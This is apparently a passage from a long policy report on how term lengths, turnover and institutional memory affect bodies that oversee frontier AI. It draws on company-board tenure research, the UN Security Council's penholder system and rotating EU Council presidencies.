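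The most serious omission in March's model is knowledge that nobody can write down. The model assumes that everything worth knowing can go into the code, so a departing expert takes little that the organisation lacks. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) lets people learn from each other directly and makes part of their knowledge impossible to codify, and its results qualify March's conclusions. Much of an overseer's procedural knowledge is also hard to codify, such as knowing which company lawyer will answer a question honestly, and is unlikely to survive in a handbook.

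### Panels of equals and chains of command

How much turnover hurts also depends on how an organisation is structured. Carley (1992), in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, simulated organisations facing a stream of similar but not identical problems, each too complex for one person to have all the information or understand it. People made decisions from their own past experience, and some left and were replaced. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover hurt hierarchies less than teams, especially when the task did not divide neatly into parts.

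An expert panel is closer to a team, and an enforcement office with managers and units is closer to a hierarchy. Some AI oversight work is easy to divide, since one person can read the chapter on cyberattacks and another the chapter on biological weapons. Deciding whether a model is safe enough overall is harder to divide, because a weakness in one safeguard may matter only in combination with a capability that someone else assessed. Carley's results suggest that high turnover would hurt a panel of equals making this kind of judgment more than it would hurt an office with a chain of command.

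Carley finds that an organisation's memory, held partly by individuals and partly in the advisory relationships between them, determines the effect of turnover. Staggered terms preserve some of those relationships, whereas a common end date breaks all of them at once, except those with the secretariat.

### Evidence from company boards

The largest body of real-world data on groups of part-time overseers comes from company boards, whose outside directors monitor managers they do not work for. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) studied 2,222 American companies between 1998 and 2010. It compared the average number of years a company's outside directors had served with the company's Tobin's Q, the ratio of its market value to the value of its assets.

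Huang and Hilary found that company value rose with the board's average tenure up to about ten years and then fell, changing little between eight and eleven years. They attribute the rise to learning and the fall to entrenchment. The differences were modest. An increase in average tenure from five to seven years was associated with a gain in value of 2.7% of a standard deviation, and a decrease from thirteen to eleven years with a gain of 1.3%. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and chief executives' pay followed the same pattern.

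Such a pattern can mislead, because a struggling company may find it hard to attract new directors and so keep its old ones too long. The study therefore looked at 151 sudden deaths of outside directors, which changed a board's average tenure without anyone choosing to change it. Compared with what would normally be expected, share prices fell by 1.4% over three days when a death moved the average away from ten years, and rose by 1% when it moved the average towards ten. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than the overall pattern, although it rests on investors' judgment of what a director was worth.

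They found that boards with short tenure did worse only at companies that outsiders found hard to understand, those that few financial analysts followed or whose profits analysts predicted badly. At easily understood companies, boards with average tenure below eight years did not do significantly worse. Frontier AI companies keep their most revealing test results secret, so they look more like the companies that are hard to understand. Long tenure generally did more harm where the chief executive was powerful, for example as a founder or as chair of the board. Several frontier AI companies are run by founders, so both short and long tenure are a risk for a body that oversees them.

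They also found that long average tenure did less damage to market value on boards that mixed long-serving and recent directors. That supports staggering as a protection against entrenchment. The mix made no difference on boards with short average tenure.

Livnat, Smith and colleagues (*Do Directors Have a Use-By Date?*, 2019) confirmed the curve in a larger sample of up to 3,800 companies from 1996 to 2016, with a peak at eight to nine years of tenure. The decline after the peak was steeper at fast-growing companies. They argue that directors' knowledge becomes outdated sooner at these companies, and they take this as a reason not to impose the same limit on every company.

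These studies measure average tenure, not term length, so they don't imply that an AI panel should have ten-year terms. If everyone serves a full term and leaves, the average at any moment is about half the term, so an average of ten years would require terms of about twenty. Three-year terms give an average of a year and a half. Livnat and colleagues also tested an investment strategy that bought shares in companies whose boards averaged more than twelve years of tenure and bet against those averaging less than two. It earned 0.49% to 0.70% a month more than expected. A staggered AI panel with three-year terms would almost always fall below the two-year cutoff.

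Company boards are an imperfect guide to AI oversight. Directors advise managers as well as monitoring them, and they are judged by the company's value, which an AI overseer may have to reduce. Most companies' businesses also change more slowly than AI does, which is the main reason to expect the best term to be shorter for AI overseers than for directors. Credit analysts may be a closer comparison, because they judge a company from outside. According to research that Livnat and colleagues cite, these analysts become more optimistic and less accurate the longer they cover a firm.

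### An illustration: how long should a term be?

A simple formula shows how the speed of change affects the best term. It is an illustration, and no one has measured the numbers in it. Suppose a new member arrives with fully up-to-date technical knowledge and no procedural knowledge. The technical knowledge decays at a rate d per year and the procedural knowledge grows at a rate g. If w is the weight of technical knowledge in the job, the member's value after t years is

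w·exp(−dt) + (1 − w)·(1 − exp(−gt)).

The table shows a member's average value over terms of different lengths, where 1 would be a member with complete knowledge of both kinds. It assumes that both kinds of knowledge have equal weight (w = 0.5) and that g = 1, so members acquire 63% of the procedural knowledge in their first year and 86% by the end of their second. It covers two rates of decay. Half of a member's technical knowledge is out of date after about 17 months at d = 0.5, and after almost seven years at d = 0.1.

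| Term | Average value when d = 0.5 | Average value when d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.577 | 0.660 |
| 2 years | 0.600 | 0.737 |
| 3 years | 0.601 | 0.774 |
| 4 years | 0.593 | 0.789 |
| 5 years | 0.584 | 0.794 |
| 8 years | 0.560 | 0.782 |

The best term is about two and a half years with fast decay and about five with slow decay. With fast decay, a member's value peaks after 1.4 years, but it is better to keep them for another year or so because a replacement would start at a value of 0.5. A member is best replaced when their current value has dropped to their average value so far.

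Term lengths near the best one give similar results, but a term that is too short does more harm than one that is too long. Five-year terms are about 3% worse than the best length if knowledge decays fast, while two-year terms are about 7% worse if it decays slowly. A four-year term comes within 1.5% of the best in both cases, so an institution unsure how fast AI expertise goes out of date would lose little by choosing one.

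The result is more sensitive to w, the weight of technical knowledge. With fast decay, once w exceeds two thirds, a member's value falls from their first day and the best term under the formula is the shortest possible. For reading a new safety report, w may be close to that high, but it is much lower for checking whether a company has kept its promises over several years. Since the same body does both, there is a reason to give the two tasks to people who serve terms of different lengths.

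The formula also ignores the work of recruiting and briefing new members, as well as the risk of capture, which would favour shorter terms. It adds the two kinds of knowledge together, as if a member whose technical knowledge was completely out of date could still do half the job. It omits memory of particular cases, which every newcomer starts without and the body may never recover. Most importantly, it assumes that members learn nothing new about AI while they serve.

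### How fast AI knowledge dates

For members who do not keep up, d is probably high. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses data OpenAI published on 13 of its models. The data show how badly each model predicted unseen text from the company's own code, after pretraining but before any further training. From 2022 to early 2026 the error fell by about 0.022 a year on OpenAI's scale. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. An expert who expected the earlier trend to continue would have badly underestimated the recent improvement.

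METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before supports the same conclusion, though less certainly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the evaluators analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Knowledge of how to test models also goes out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so an evaluator's old methods may no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

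These figures describe the models, though, not the people who study them. Knowing how to design a fair experiment, or how companies word claims they cannot support, stays useful for many years. For hands-on testing, d is probably closer to 0.5 than to 0.1, and for oversight as a whole it is probably somewhere between the two.

The rate also depends on the access a body gives its members. People who can run tests on current models and question companies' staff will stay more up to date, which lowers d and favours longer terms. In the illustration, cutting d from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the best achievable average from 0.60 to 0.79, whereas choosing between a two-year and a five-year term never changes the average by more than 0.06. A body that wants knowledgeable members therefore has more to gain from giving them access than from choosing the ideal term length. The confidentiality rules of the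 EU's scientific panel prevent most members from seeing the company data for any given task.

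## How do two-year members of the UN Security Council fare beside permanent ones?

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the UK and the US are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten to two-year terms, five each year. A substantive resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it.

At the start of January, the elected members have served an average of six months. By the end of December, just before five of them leave, the average is eighteen months. The permanent members have served for decades. Their ambassadors change, but each new one is supported by a mission and a foreign ministry that dealt with the same subjects the year before.

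The Security Council is a rare case of one body where some members serve short terms and others serve without limit. Comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of length of service, because permanent members also have the veto, and most of them have more money, staff and military power than most elected members.

### How the penholder system works

One measure of a member's influence is how often it writes the Council's decisions. The member that drafts texts and leads negotiations on a subject is called the penholder. The penholder also tends to request emergency meetings, organise the Council's visits and speak first in discussions, according to *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) by Security Council Report, a New York non-profit that follows the Council's daily work.

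To renew a peacekeeping mission's mandate, an active penholder may start by taking diplomats to visit the mission. It consults the other permanent members privately, sometimes showing them an early draft, and on African subjects it now often consults the three African members too. It then talks to elected members one by one, and to the host government, the countries that supply troops and UN staff. It emails the draft to all fifteen members, who go through it line by line, usually at the penholder's own diplomatic mission. The penholder revises the text, sets a deadline for objections and negotiates with any member that objects. The final version goes "in blue", meaning it is ready for a vote, usually within 24 hours. The vote comes about two to three weeks after the draft goes to all fifteen members.

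An elected member may therefore have two weeks to respond to a text that the permanent members have already discussed. A newcomer has only the text to work from, whereas a diplomat who was there for the last renewal remembers which phrases took days to agree and which ones a government gave up easily.

The penholder system developed gradually. In the early 1990s the Council's president, a role that rotates monthly, generally ran negotiations that included all members. By the late 2000s France, the UK and the US held the pen on most country-specific subjects, and they still hold or share it on 34 of the 45 active agenda items. They say the main reason is their institutional memory and capacity. In 2011, during India's two-year term, its ambassador complained that it took "quite a while to understand what the concept of a pen holder is".

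### Who drafted the resolutions of 2025

The Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025. Security Council Report lists the penholder for each, which gives the following count.

| Penholder | Resolutions |
|---|---|
| France, the UK or the US alone | 28 (UK 11, US 11, France 6) |
| France or the US with an elected member | 7 |
| The US with Russia | 2 |
| China with Denmark | 1 |
| Elected members only | 4 |
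| None (elections to the International Court of Justice) | 2 |

France, the UK and the US wrote or helped write 37 of the 42 resolutions that had a penholder. Elected members wrote or helped write 12, although they fill two thirds of the seats. Of the four they wrote without a permanent member, only Greece's resolution on Bosnia dealt with a particular country. The others covered the peaceful settlement of disputes, peacebuilding, and young people's role in peace and security.

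Short terms probably explain some of this preference for general themes. A member that wants to achieve something in two years will look for work it can finish. Security Council Report notes that elected members often plan such texts around the month they hold the presidency.

The figures do not show that elected members are bad at drafting. The Council also issued eight presidential statements in 2025, and elected members wrote five of them on their own. These statements carry less weight than resolutions but need the consent of all fifteen members.

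The institutional memory that comes with long service helps a member do a penholder's job well, but it can't be the whole reason why Britain, France and the United States hold most of the pens. China and Russia have been permanent members for just as long, yet China does not appear to have held a pen before 2025, and Russia holds or shares only a few. The three Western members also decide when and with whom to share a pen, and they often choose elected members who already agree with them.

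### Separating the veto from the short term

Merz (2023), in *Elected UN Security Council members increase their impact*, attributes the permanent members' influence to the veto, which lets them block what they dislike, and to their permanence, which has given them a deep knowledge of the Council's working methods and precedents. Langmore and Farrall (2016), in *Can Elected Members Make a Difference in the UN Security Council?*, add military and economic power, which they consider more important than the veto.

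Some of the elected members' best-known defeats came from vetoes, which longer terms would not have prevented. In 2024 and 2025 all ten elected members jointly drafted three resolutions on Gaza that won 14 votes each, and the US vetoed all three. In 2021 Russia vetoed a text on climate and security that Ireland and Niger had drafted and 113 states had co-sponsored.

Seven elected members can also block a resolution by jointly withholding their votes, which leaves it short of the nine it needs to pass, but a permanent member can block one alone.

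The effect of short terms is easier to see in whether an elected member's work continues after the member leaves the Council. The permanent members' veto does not change when a term ends on 31 December, so if a project stops at the new year, something other than the veto is probably responsible.

### What happens to a subject when its penholder leaves

In 2019 Germany joined the UK as penholder on sanctions against Libya and on Darfur in Sudan. This was one of the first times a Western permanent member had shared a country file with an elected member. Germany left the Council at the end of 2020. According to Security Council Report, a member that joined in 2021 asked the UK about sharing the Libya file and learned that Germany had been an exception.

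When Germany left the Council, the elected members lost their place in the drafting as well as one delegation's knowledge of Libya. The UK had made the arrangement with Germany, not with whoever held the seat next, so even perfect handover notes would not have saved it. Shared drafting can also end while the elected member is still on the Council. France shared the file on the Democratic Republic of the Congo with Sierra Leone in 2024 but not in 2025, the second year of Sierra Leone's term.

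On West Africa, by contrast, the role of penholder, or lead drafter, passes to whichever country next holds the region's seat. The Council's West African member has had the role since 2016, when the UN set up its present office for West Africa and the Sahel, and has shared it since 2018 with an elected Western European member.

| Year | West African penholder | European penholder |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Côte d'Ivoire | Sweden |
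| 2019 | Côte d'Ivoire | Belgium |
| 2020 | Niger | Belgium |
| 2021 | Niger | Ireland |
| 2022 | Ghana | Ireland |
| 2023 | Ghana | Switzerland |
| 2024 | Sierra Leone | Switzerland |
| 2025 | Sierra Leone | Denmark |
| 2026 | Liberia | Denmark |

One of the two partners changes every January, because the West African members join in even years and their European partners in odd ones. Each newcomer spends its first year working with a country that has done the job for a year, and in its second year it can teach the next one. No permanent member has had to take part. Nobody has compared the quality of these texts with those on other subjects, but the arrangement has lasted through eight changes of partner.

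Humanitarian aid to Syria was a harder test, because lives depended on it and Russia kept threatening to end the deliveries. Australia and Luxembourg took up the subject in 2013, when the permanent members were deadlocked over the war, and Jordan joined them the next year. In July 2014 the Council authorised aid deliveries across specific borders without the Syrian government's consent. Two or three elected members at a time continued this work until 2023.

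The riskiest handover came at the end of 2022, when both penholders, Ireland and Norway, left the Council together. The cross-border authorisation for Syria was up for renewal on 9 January 2023, nine days after their terms ended. Ireland and Norway had already prepared the text and quietly persuaded Russia to accept it. Switzerland and Brazil took over as penholders and secured its adoption. Brazil had been on the Council for a year, though not as penholder on Syria. In July 2023 Russia vetoed the next renewal, and the authorisation ended.

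Successive elected members managed a difficult file for ten years until a veto stopped them, though not entirely on their own. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, writing alongside Merz, recalls that in 2021 the US essentially negotiated the renewal directly with Russia.

The role of main penholder on Afghanistan passed from elected members to a permanent one, partly because Japan had to leave the Council before members had agreed on its successor. Elected members had held the role since 2012. Japan had it in 2024, its last year on the Council, and China, Pakistan and South Korea all showed interest in taking over. The US resisted the idea of China doing so. In February 2025 two pairs of countries circulated rival drafts to renew the UN mission's mandate, and the Council agreed that its presidents for February and March, China and Denmark, would lead the talks. China later became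 the sole penholder.

Newcomers sometimes succeed where experienced members have been stuck. The Council had failed to agree on a statement about the UN's Central Africa office since 2019, largely because of a dispute over references to climate change. In 2024 Mozambique, then a two-year member, led the drafting jointly with the UK and reportedly played a key part in winning Russia's support. The Council adopted a statement that November. The UK already knew the history of the dispute, and Mozambique had a better relationship with Russia.

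### Australia's two years

Australia joined the Council in January 2013 after 26 years away. In the 1980s the Council had passed about 20 resolutions a year. In 2012 it passed 53 and held 374 formal and informal meetings. One Australian delegate compared joining to arriving at a dinner party where 44 intense conversations were under way and having to say something sensible in all of them.

Langmore and Farrall write that few elected members have institutional memory of an earlier term, which lets permanent members outmanoeuvre them on procedure. Australia was better placed than most because it had about forty people in New York by the end of its term, close ties to the US and the UK, and the lead in drafting resolutions on Afghanistan, a role it inherited from Germany. It used its two months as president to get the Council to pass its first resolutions on small arms and on police in peacekeeping.

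Australia's clearest success came late in its term. On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people, including 38 residents of Australia. The US and the UK were reluctant to lead on a resolution, so Australia drafted one demanding that investigators get access to the site. The Council adopted it four days after the crash. Langmore and Farrall attribute this speed partly to working relationships that Australian diplomats had built over the previous eighteen months. If the crash had happened in Australia's first few weeks on the Council, its diplomats would have had to negotiate with people they barely knew.

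Australia's largest failure also came late. In November 2014 it opened talks on a resolution to help countries carry out UN sanctions, based on a review it had sponsored that summer. Russia demanded so many changes that the text would have become almost unrecognisable, and Australia withdrew it as its term ran out. A permanent member could have tried again the following year. Langmore and Farrall suggest that Australia may have been a confident elected member standing by a principle, or that it may have spent its last months on the wrong project, since Russia was almost certain to obstruct the draft.

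The British ambassador said that Australia had made more impact than any other elected member in a decade. That is somewhat encouraging for short-term members, but most of them cannot match the forty people Australia sent.

### Preparing for a two-year term

For its first 55 years, the Council kept newly elected members out of its closed consultations until the day their terms began. In 2000 it began letting them observe for one month beforehand, and since 2016 they have had three months, starting on 1 October. Sievers and Daws (2020) explain in *2019 presidential note expands access of incoming elected members* that these members may now also receive the Council's papers from 1 August and watch negotiations over draft texts without speaking. In exceptional circumstances, a Council member can ask to exclude them from a particular meeting.

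From October to December, twenty delegations attend Council meetings, including the five about to leave and the five that will replace them. Holding elections earlier in the year has also helped. Australia won its seat in October 2012 and had little more than two months to prepare, but the General Assembly now votes in June.

Finland started an annual workshop, "Hitting the Ground Running", for new members in 2003. The UN and some of the permanent members also train them, so newcomers learn part of the job from countries they will be negotiating against. Some incoming members have placed staff with a current member to learn, or hired people from a departing delegation. These are probably the best ways to pass on unwritten procedural knowledge.

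Nobody has measured how much such preparation improves a member's performance. Boutellis (2022), in *Lessons from E10 Engagement on the Security Council*, drew on interviews with diplomats from fifteen member states and concluded that preparation is generally a key to a successful term. But he notes two exceptions that performed to a high standard. Jordan won its seat on 6 December 2013, less than four weeks before its term began, and Panama won its seat in November 2006 as a last-minute compromise. These cases suggest that good diplomats may matter more than long preparation.

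Political delays can also use up the time that elected members save by preparing. By convention, elected members chair the committees that oversee sanctions, and new chairs should know their assignments by 1 October of the year before they start. As of 25 May 2026, the Council had still not agreed on that year's chairs. By then, the members that joined in January had served a fifth of their terms.

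Written records have served elected members less well than personal contacts. Some governments review their own terms, but they seldom share the results, according to the International Peace Institute's *Passing the Baton* (2024), a note on a meeting of current, former and prospective members. Records also go out of date. When Brazil returned after more than a decade away, it found that the politics had changed too much for its old experience to be a complete guide. In 2022 Ireland and the United Arab Emirates wrote a practical handbook for elected members and circulated it privately. An outside organisation, Security Council Report, keeps some of the memory that elected members cannot keep themselves. Langmore and Farrall describe its publications as a "virtual institutional memory" on which diplomats repeatedly draw.

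The elected members have also begun to organise as a group. In 2018 they agreed to meet at least monthly under a coordinator and to show each other drafts early. That November, they and the five incoming members made closing gaps in institutional memory one of their aims, according to *With adoption of three key documents, momentum accelerates for enhanced E10 impact* (Sievers and Daws, 2018). The best example of what followed is climate and security, which Sweden promoted in 2017 and 2018, Germany in 2019 and 2020, then Ireland and Norway, then Switzerland and Malta. The Council still hasn't adopted a resolution on it, but a growing number of its texts mention it.

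An elected member that drafts texts jointly with a permanent one can immediately draw on its partner's long memory. In 2018 the elected members proposed that the chair of a sanctions committee should automatically share the drafting on that committee's subject. Only three chairs ever have: Germany on Libya, Mexico on Mali and Sierra Leone on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Security Council Report warns that even when drafting is shared, the permanent member may do nearly all the work while the elected one only lends its name. The elected member would then learn little from an arrangement that gives its partner credibility.

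### The Council's work on AI

The Security Council has no separate agenda item or regular report on AI, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). The Council discusses AI when a member decides to raise it.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | End of term |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | UK | First formal meeting on AI | Permanent |
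| December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Informal meeting on AI and disinformation | December 2023 |
| October 2024 | Switzerland | Statement on scientific developments and security | December 2024 |
| December 2024 | US | Formal meeting on AI | Permanent |
| April 2025 | Greece, with France, South Korea and others | Informal meeting on safe and trustworthy AI | December 2026 (Greece) |
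| September 2025 | South Korea | First open debate on AI | December 2025 |
| December 2025 | Slovenia, with Denmark, France and Greece | Joint statement on AI | December 2025 (Slovenia) |

Apart from Greece's meeting, every initiative led by an elected member came in the last four months of its term, which left almost no time to follow up. Slovenia issued its statement on its last day, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The timing is partly due to the rotating presidency, since each month's president chooses the special debates and an elected member holds the presidency only once or twice a term. Denmark and Greece leave at the end of December 2026, so from January France will be the only one of the four still on the Council.

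By March 2026, Switzerland's text was the only one the Council had adopted on technology as a subject in its own right. It commits the Council to taking scientific advances into account more systematically. Earlier drafts also encouraged the Secretary-General to cover such advances in his reports on particular conflicts, mentioned expert advice, and referred to anticipating the effects of science, but negotiators removed all three. Switzerland left the Council ten weeks after the text was adopted.

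Almost two years after the statement, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* found that the Council still had no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks. The Council had held another informal discussion of AI on 2 September 2026, about its practical uses in preventing and resolving conflicts.

Rotation is not the main obstacle to the Council's work on AI. Russia doubts that the Council should take up AI as a general theme. In 2021 Estonia, then an elected member, consulted the others about a statement on cyber threats, but gave up after finding them divided over international law and the General Assembly's role. The permanent members have not provided continuity either, and a permanent seat does not stop a government from losing interest. The UK and the US each called a meeting on AI, but neither meeting led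 to a regular process. At the American meeting, according to the UN Security Council's record, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI's growth was "outpacing our ability to govern it". The US has since come to oppose centralised AI governance.

Permanent members can also deprive the Council of expertise. For years a panel of experts tracked how North Korea used cyberattacks to steal money and evade sanctions. Its work gave the Council some of its best technical knowledge of a digital threat. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in 2024.

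Security Council Report proposes an informal expert group on technology that would bring members' specialists together, for example before the Council renews a mission's mandate. One or two interested members could start it without a resolution or every member's agreement. The UK started such a group on the protection of civilians in 2009, and it still meets, with briefings from the UN's humanitarian office. That example is promising, but the UK has a permanent seat. Germany, then an elected member, launched a similar group on climate with others in 2020, which is a closer parallel for a country that will soon have to hand over the chair. The proposed group would also draw on the UN's disarmament office, whose staff stay when a member's term ends.

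The other main proposal is a standing record of agreed language, which the UN Secretariat would keep up to date. Security Council Report has already compiled a first version. The record would save new members weeks of searching and make it harder for anyone to claim that the Council had never said something. A member taking office in January could look up what the Council agreed in October 2024, but would still have to ask Switzerland which passages it lost in negotiation and which governments objected to them and might object again.

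## Does a presidency that changes every six months weaken the EU Council?

Unlike an elected member leaving the Security Council, a government that hands over the EU Council presidency keeps its seat, so its successor can still consult it at every meeting.

In the Council of the EU, ministers from the 27 member states adopt EU laws, usually together with the European Parliament. It is separate from the European Council, where heads of state or government set the EU's general direction. Coman, Costa and Sierens (2024) point out in *Introduction* that each country presides only once every thirteen and a half years, and that the key people from its last presidency have often moved on by then.

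### What the presidency does

The ministers and officials of the country holding the presidency chair most of the Council's meetings for six months, including the working parties in which national officials go through proposals line by line. Romania's presidency in early 2019 involved more than 3,000 meetings. The presidency decides which working parties meet, when and for how long. When governments disagree, it hears each government's limits in private talks known as confessionals, keeps the single negotiating text up to date and proposes compromises.

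The presidency also negotiates for the whole Council with the Parliament and the Commission in informal meetings called trilogues. Less than 10% of EU legislation involved a trilogue in 2005, but about 75% did in 2016, according to *Entrepreneurs of Compromise* (Vaznonytė, 2022). A new presidency may therefore have to take over a negotiation halfway through, opposite Parliament negotiators who have been there from the start.

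The Council's handbook requires the presidency to be neutral about the content of a law but accepts that it will favour its own priorities when planning the Council's time.

### What stays in place

Coman and colleagues describe the General Secretariat, the Council's permanent staff, as its institutional memory. It advises every presidency and gives extra support to countries with small administrations, which can struggle to find the roughly 2,000 civil servants the job may require. Each country also has a permanent mission in Brussels, and the heads of these missions meet at least weekly to prepare ministers' decisions. They know each other and the files regardless of which country holds the presidency.

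Since 2007, countries have held the presidency in fixed groups of three, called trios, each with a joint 18-month programme. The current trio is Ireland, Lithuania and Greece, according to the Council of the EU. A trio provides less continuity than the troika that EU foreign policy used from 1981 to 1999, in which the country holding the presidency worked with its predecessor and successor. The troika changed one member at each handover, much like a body with staggered terms, whereas a trio is replaced all at once and the next three countries write a new programme.

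Vaznonytė finds the programmes weak in practice. They tend to be broad, because each trio mixes countries with different interests, and they are often out of date by the last of the three terms. The ministries that coordinate a presidency also take more part in trio work than the ministries with subject expertise. A law already under negotiation depends less on the programme, since the next presidency inherits the draft anyway. Under rules from 2002, the incoming country can start chairing a working party early if most of the work on a file will fall in its term.

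### Does the chair bend decisions towards its own position?

Researchers have studied the presidency's bias far more than its competence. Three of the main studies use the same data on 66 Commission proposals pending between 1999 and 2001. For each disputed issue, experts placed the final outcome and the positions of every government, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100.

To tell whether the chair had any influence, a researcher needs an estimate of what would have happened without it. Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, used a weighted average of governments' positions:

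predicted outcome = Σ(wᵢ·xᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here xᵢ is a government's position, and wᵢ combines its voting power with how much it cares about the issue. Suppose the formula predicts 50, the presidency wants 80, and the Council settles on 60. The outcome is then ten points closer to the presidency's position than predicted. Schalk and colleagues found that presidencies gained bargaining power only in the final stages of a negotiation.

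Thomson (2008), in *The council presidency in the European Union*, measured how far each legislative outcome was from each government's position. He found that outcomes were closer to the position of the country that held the presidency when the Council adopted the law, even after he controlled for other sources of bargaining success, such as a country's voting power and how extreme its position was.

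Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, considers it misleading to compare distances across issues, as both studies do. Every issue has the same 100-point scale, so ten points on a minor technical standard count as much as ten points on a major subsidy. He analysed each issue separately and tested the outcomes against two predictions. The first was a compromise like the weighted average above. The second was the result of hard bargaining, in which the least eager government whose vote is still needed gets its way. If seven governments stand in a line from left to right, the current policy is at the far left and a change needs five votes, that government is the third from the left, because the four to its right want to move further but cannot change the policy without its vote.

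Warntjen also accounted for support from the Commission and the Parliament, and he too found that a country gains from holding the presidency at the end.

The three studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share a dataset from when the EU had only 15 members. They also have a selection problem. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, a review of the research, cites the political scientist Mareike Kleine's argument that presidencies shelve files on which they are in a minority, because nobody would trust them to broker a deal. If so, the laws that pass under a presidency are mostly ones it already liked, and the outcome will be close to its position whether or not it had any influence. Studies of the EU budget offer stronger evidence of influence. They find that countries receive more money when they preside during budget talks, although the others could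 outvote them.

These studies do not show whether rotation makes the Council less competent, because they do not measure whether a law was well drafted or whether a new chair wasted months relearning what the last one knew. If a country in its first presidency moves the final text towards its own position, that is even a sign of some skill.

### Who controls the timetable

The presidency has more control over the Council's timetable. Britain had serious reservations about a directive limiting working hours, and it stalled the negotiations when it held the presidency in 1992. Its successor could resume them roughly where they had stopped, and the Council adopted the directive in 1993. In 1999 Germany inherited an informal agreement on the disposal of old cars. It postponed formal adoption until the end of its term and used the delay to gather enough governments to block the deal, so its successor,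 unlike Britain's, faced a different balance of votes.

Smaller differences between presidencies are common. A working party on a noise directive met four times each under Germany and Finland, but only once under Portugal. *Steering the Union* (Warntjen 2007) looked for such differences in environmental policy from 1984 to 2001. It used parties' election manifestos to estimate how much each presiding government cared about the environment, and found that the Council passed a larger share of pending environmental proposals under governments that cared more.

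The broadest evidence comes from Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*. He obtained the Council's meeting records for 1995 to 2014, which contained almost 79,000 entries, identified the working-party meetings and calculated what share of meeting time went to each of 17 policy areas every month. After removing long-term trends, he split each month's share into four parts:

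share of meeting time = average + presidency effect + time-of-year effect + remainder

Differences between presidencies accounted for more than 10% of the variation in most policy areas. The share was 37% in research and 29% in telecommunications, whose working party later negotiated the AI Act. If presidencies only followed the agenda they inherited, these shares would be close to zero.

Häge calls this a "hoop test", meaning that a theory must pass it but passing does not prove the theory. He did not measure what each presidency wanted, and some of the variation may come from outside events that happened to last about six months. Still, the results strongly suggest that handovers change what the Council pays attention to.

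Environment was the exception, at 0%. A single working party handled all the EU's internal environmental policy and by convention met every week, so the presidency had little discretion over how much time to give it. A body that oversees AI could copy this with very little effort by scheduling its most important recurring work on regular dates that a new chair cannot easily cancel.

### First-time and small presidencies

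Cross and Vaznonytė (2020), in *Can we do what we say we will do?*, come closest to measuring competence. They found that the priority a presidency gives to a policy area affects how efficiently the Council legislates there, but the effect depends on how effective the presiding country's government is at home. This is evidence that the quality of the chair matters, but it does not separate experience of holding the presidency from good administration in general, and a well-run country could do well on its first attempt.

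Latvia held its first presidency in early 2015, as the number of migrants reaching Europe rose sharply. It called the relevant meetings and began the debate on relocating refugees, but Vaznonytė writes that it acted mostly as a preparatory body for the European Council and left the lead to others. Luxembourg, which followed in its twelfth presidency, activated the EU's crisis-response arrangements and got the Council to agree on relocating refugees from Italy and Greece.

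Experience probably helped, since Luxembourg had long-standing contacts in the Commission. But it also had more money, more staff working on migration and six extra months to see the crisis coming. Its bolder approach wasn't clearly better, either. The Council adopted the relocation plan by majority vote over the opposition of Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic, and governments later relocated only a minority of the people the plan covered.

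Croatia, another newcomer, held the presidency when Covid-19 arrived in early 2020. It activated the same crisis arrangements in January, before the virus had spread widely in Europe, and organised informal meetings of transport, telecommunications and tourism ministers. Vaznonytė considers it an active and efficient mediator. Germany, which came next, achieved far more, including an agreement on the EU's recovery fund, but it started with far more influence.

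These cases suggest that a competent administration with a good secretariat can run the Council without having done it before. Coman and colleagues conclude that no presidency has ever performed badly enough to endanger the EU's functioning. They credit the General Secretariat, the trio system and the routines that have built up around the job. But in 1979, three senior figures known as the Three Wise Men wrote of "the virtual breakdown in Council work" under some particularly bad presidencies. They asked for more administrative support, and later presidencies got it.

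### The Lisbon Treaty as a test

Governments had worried about six-month presidencies for decades. In 1975 a report by Leo Tindemans, the Belgian prime minister, proposed doubling the term to a year. The EU's enlargement in 2004 created the decisive pressure for change. Supporters of rotation had argued that it treated countries equally and taught their administrations how the EU works. With 15 members, a country presided every seven and a half years and some of its officials could use what they had learned the last time, but with 25 members the wait grew to twelve and a half years.

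The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, ended rotation where governments thought continuity mattered most. The European Council now elects a president for two and a half years, renewable once. The High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, chairs the foreign ministers' meetings and normally serves for five years. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* explains that rotation ended in these two bodies because the European Council sets medium- and long-term strategy and foreign ministers deal with conflicts that can last for years. Most other ministers' meetings kept the rotating chair, since a six-month delay to an ordinary law does less harm.

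In principle this was a good experiment, because some Council meetings gained lasting chairs while others kept rotating ones. Vaznonytė finds that foreign and economic affairs take up a large and stable part of the Council's agenda, while subjects such as regional policy and civil rights rise and fall with each presidency. But this is weak evidence that lasting chairs make the agenda more stable. Foreign ministers had a rotating chair for 15 of the 20 years in Häge's data, yet differences between presidencies typically moved foreign affairs' share of meeting time by only about 3% of its usual level, compared with 29% for telecommunications. Foreign affairs covers so many subjects that more time for one tends to mean less for another, which keeps the total steady.

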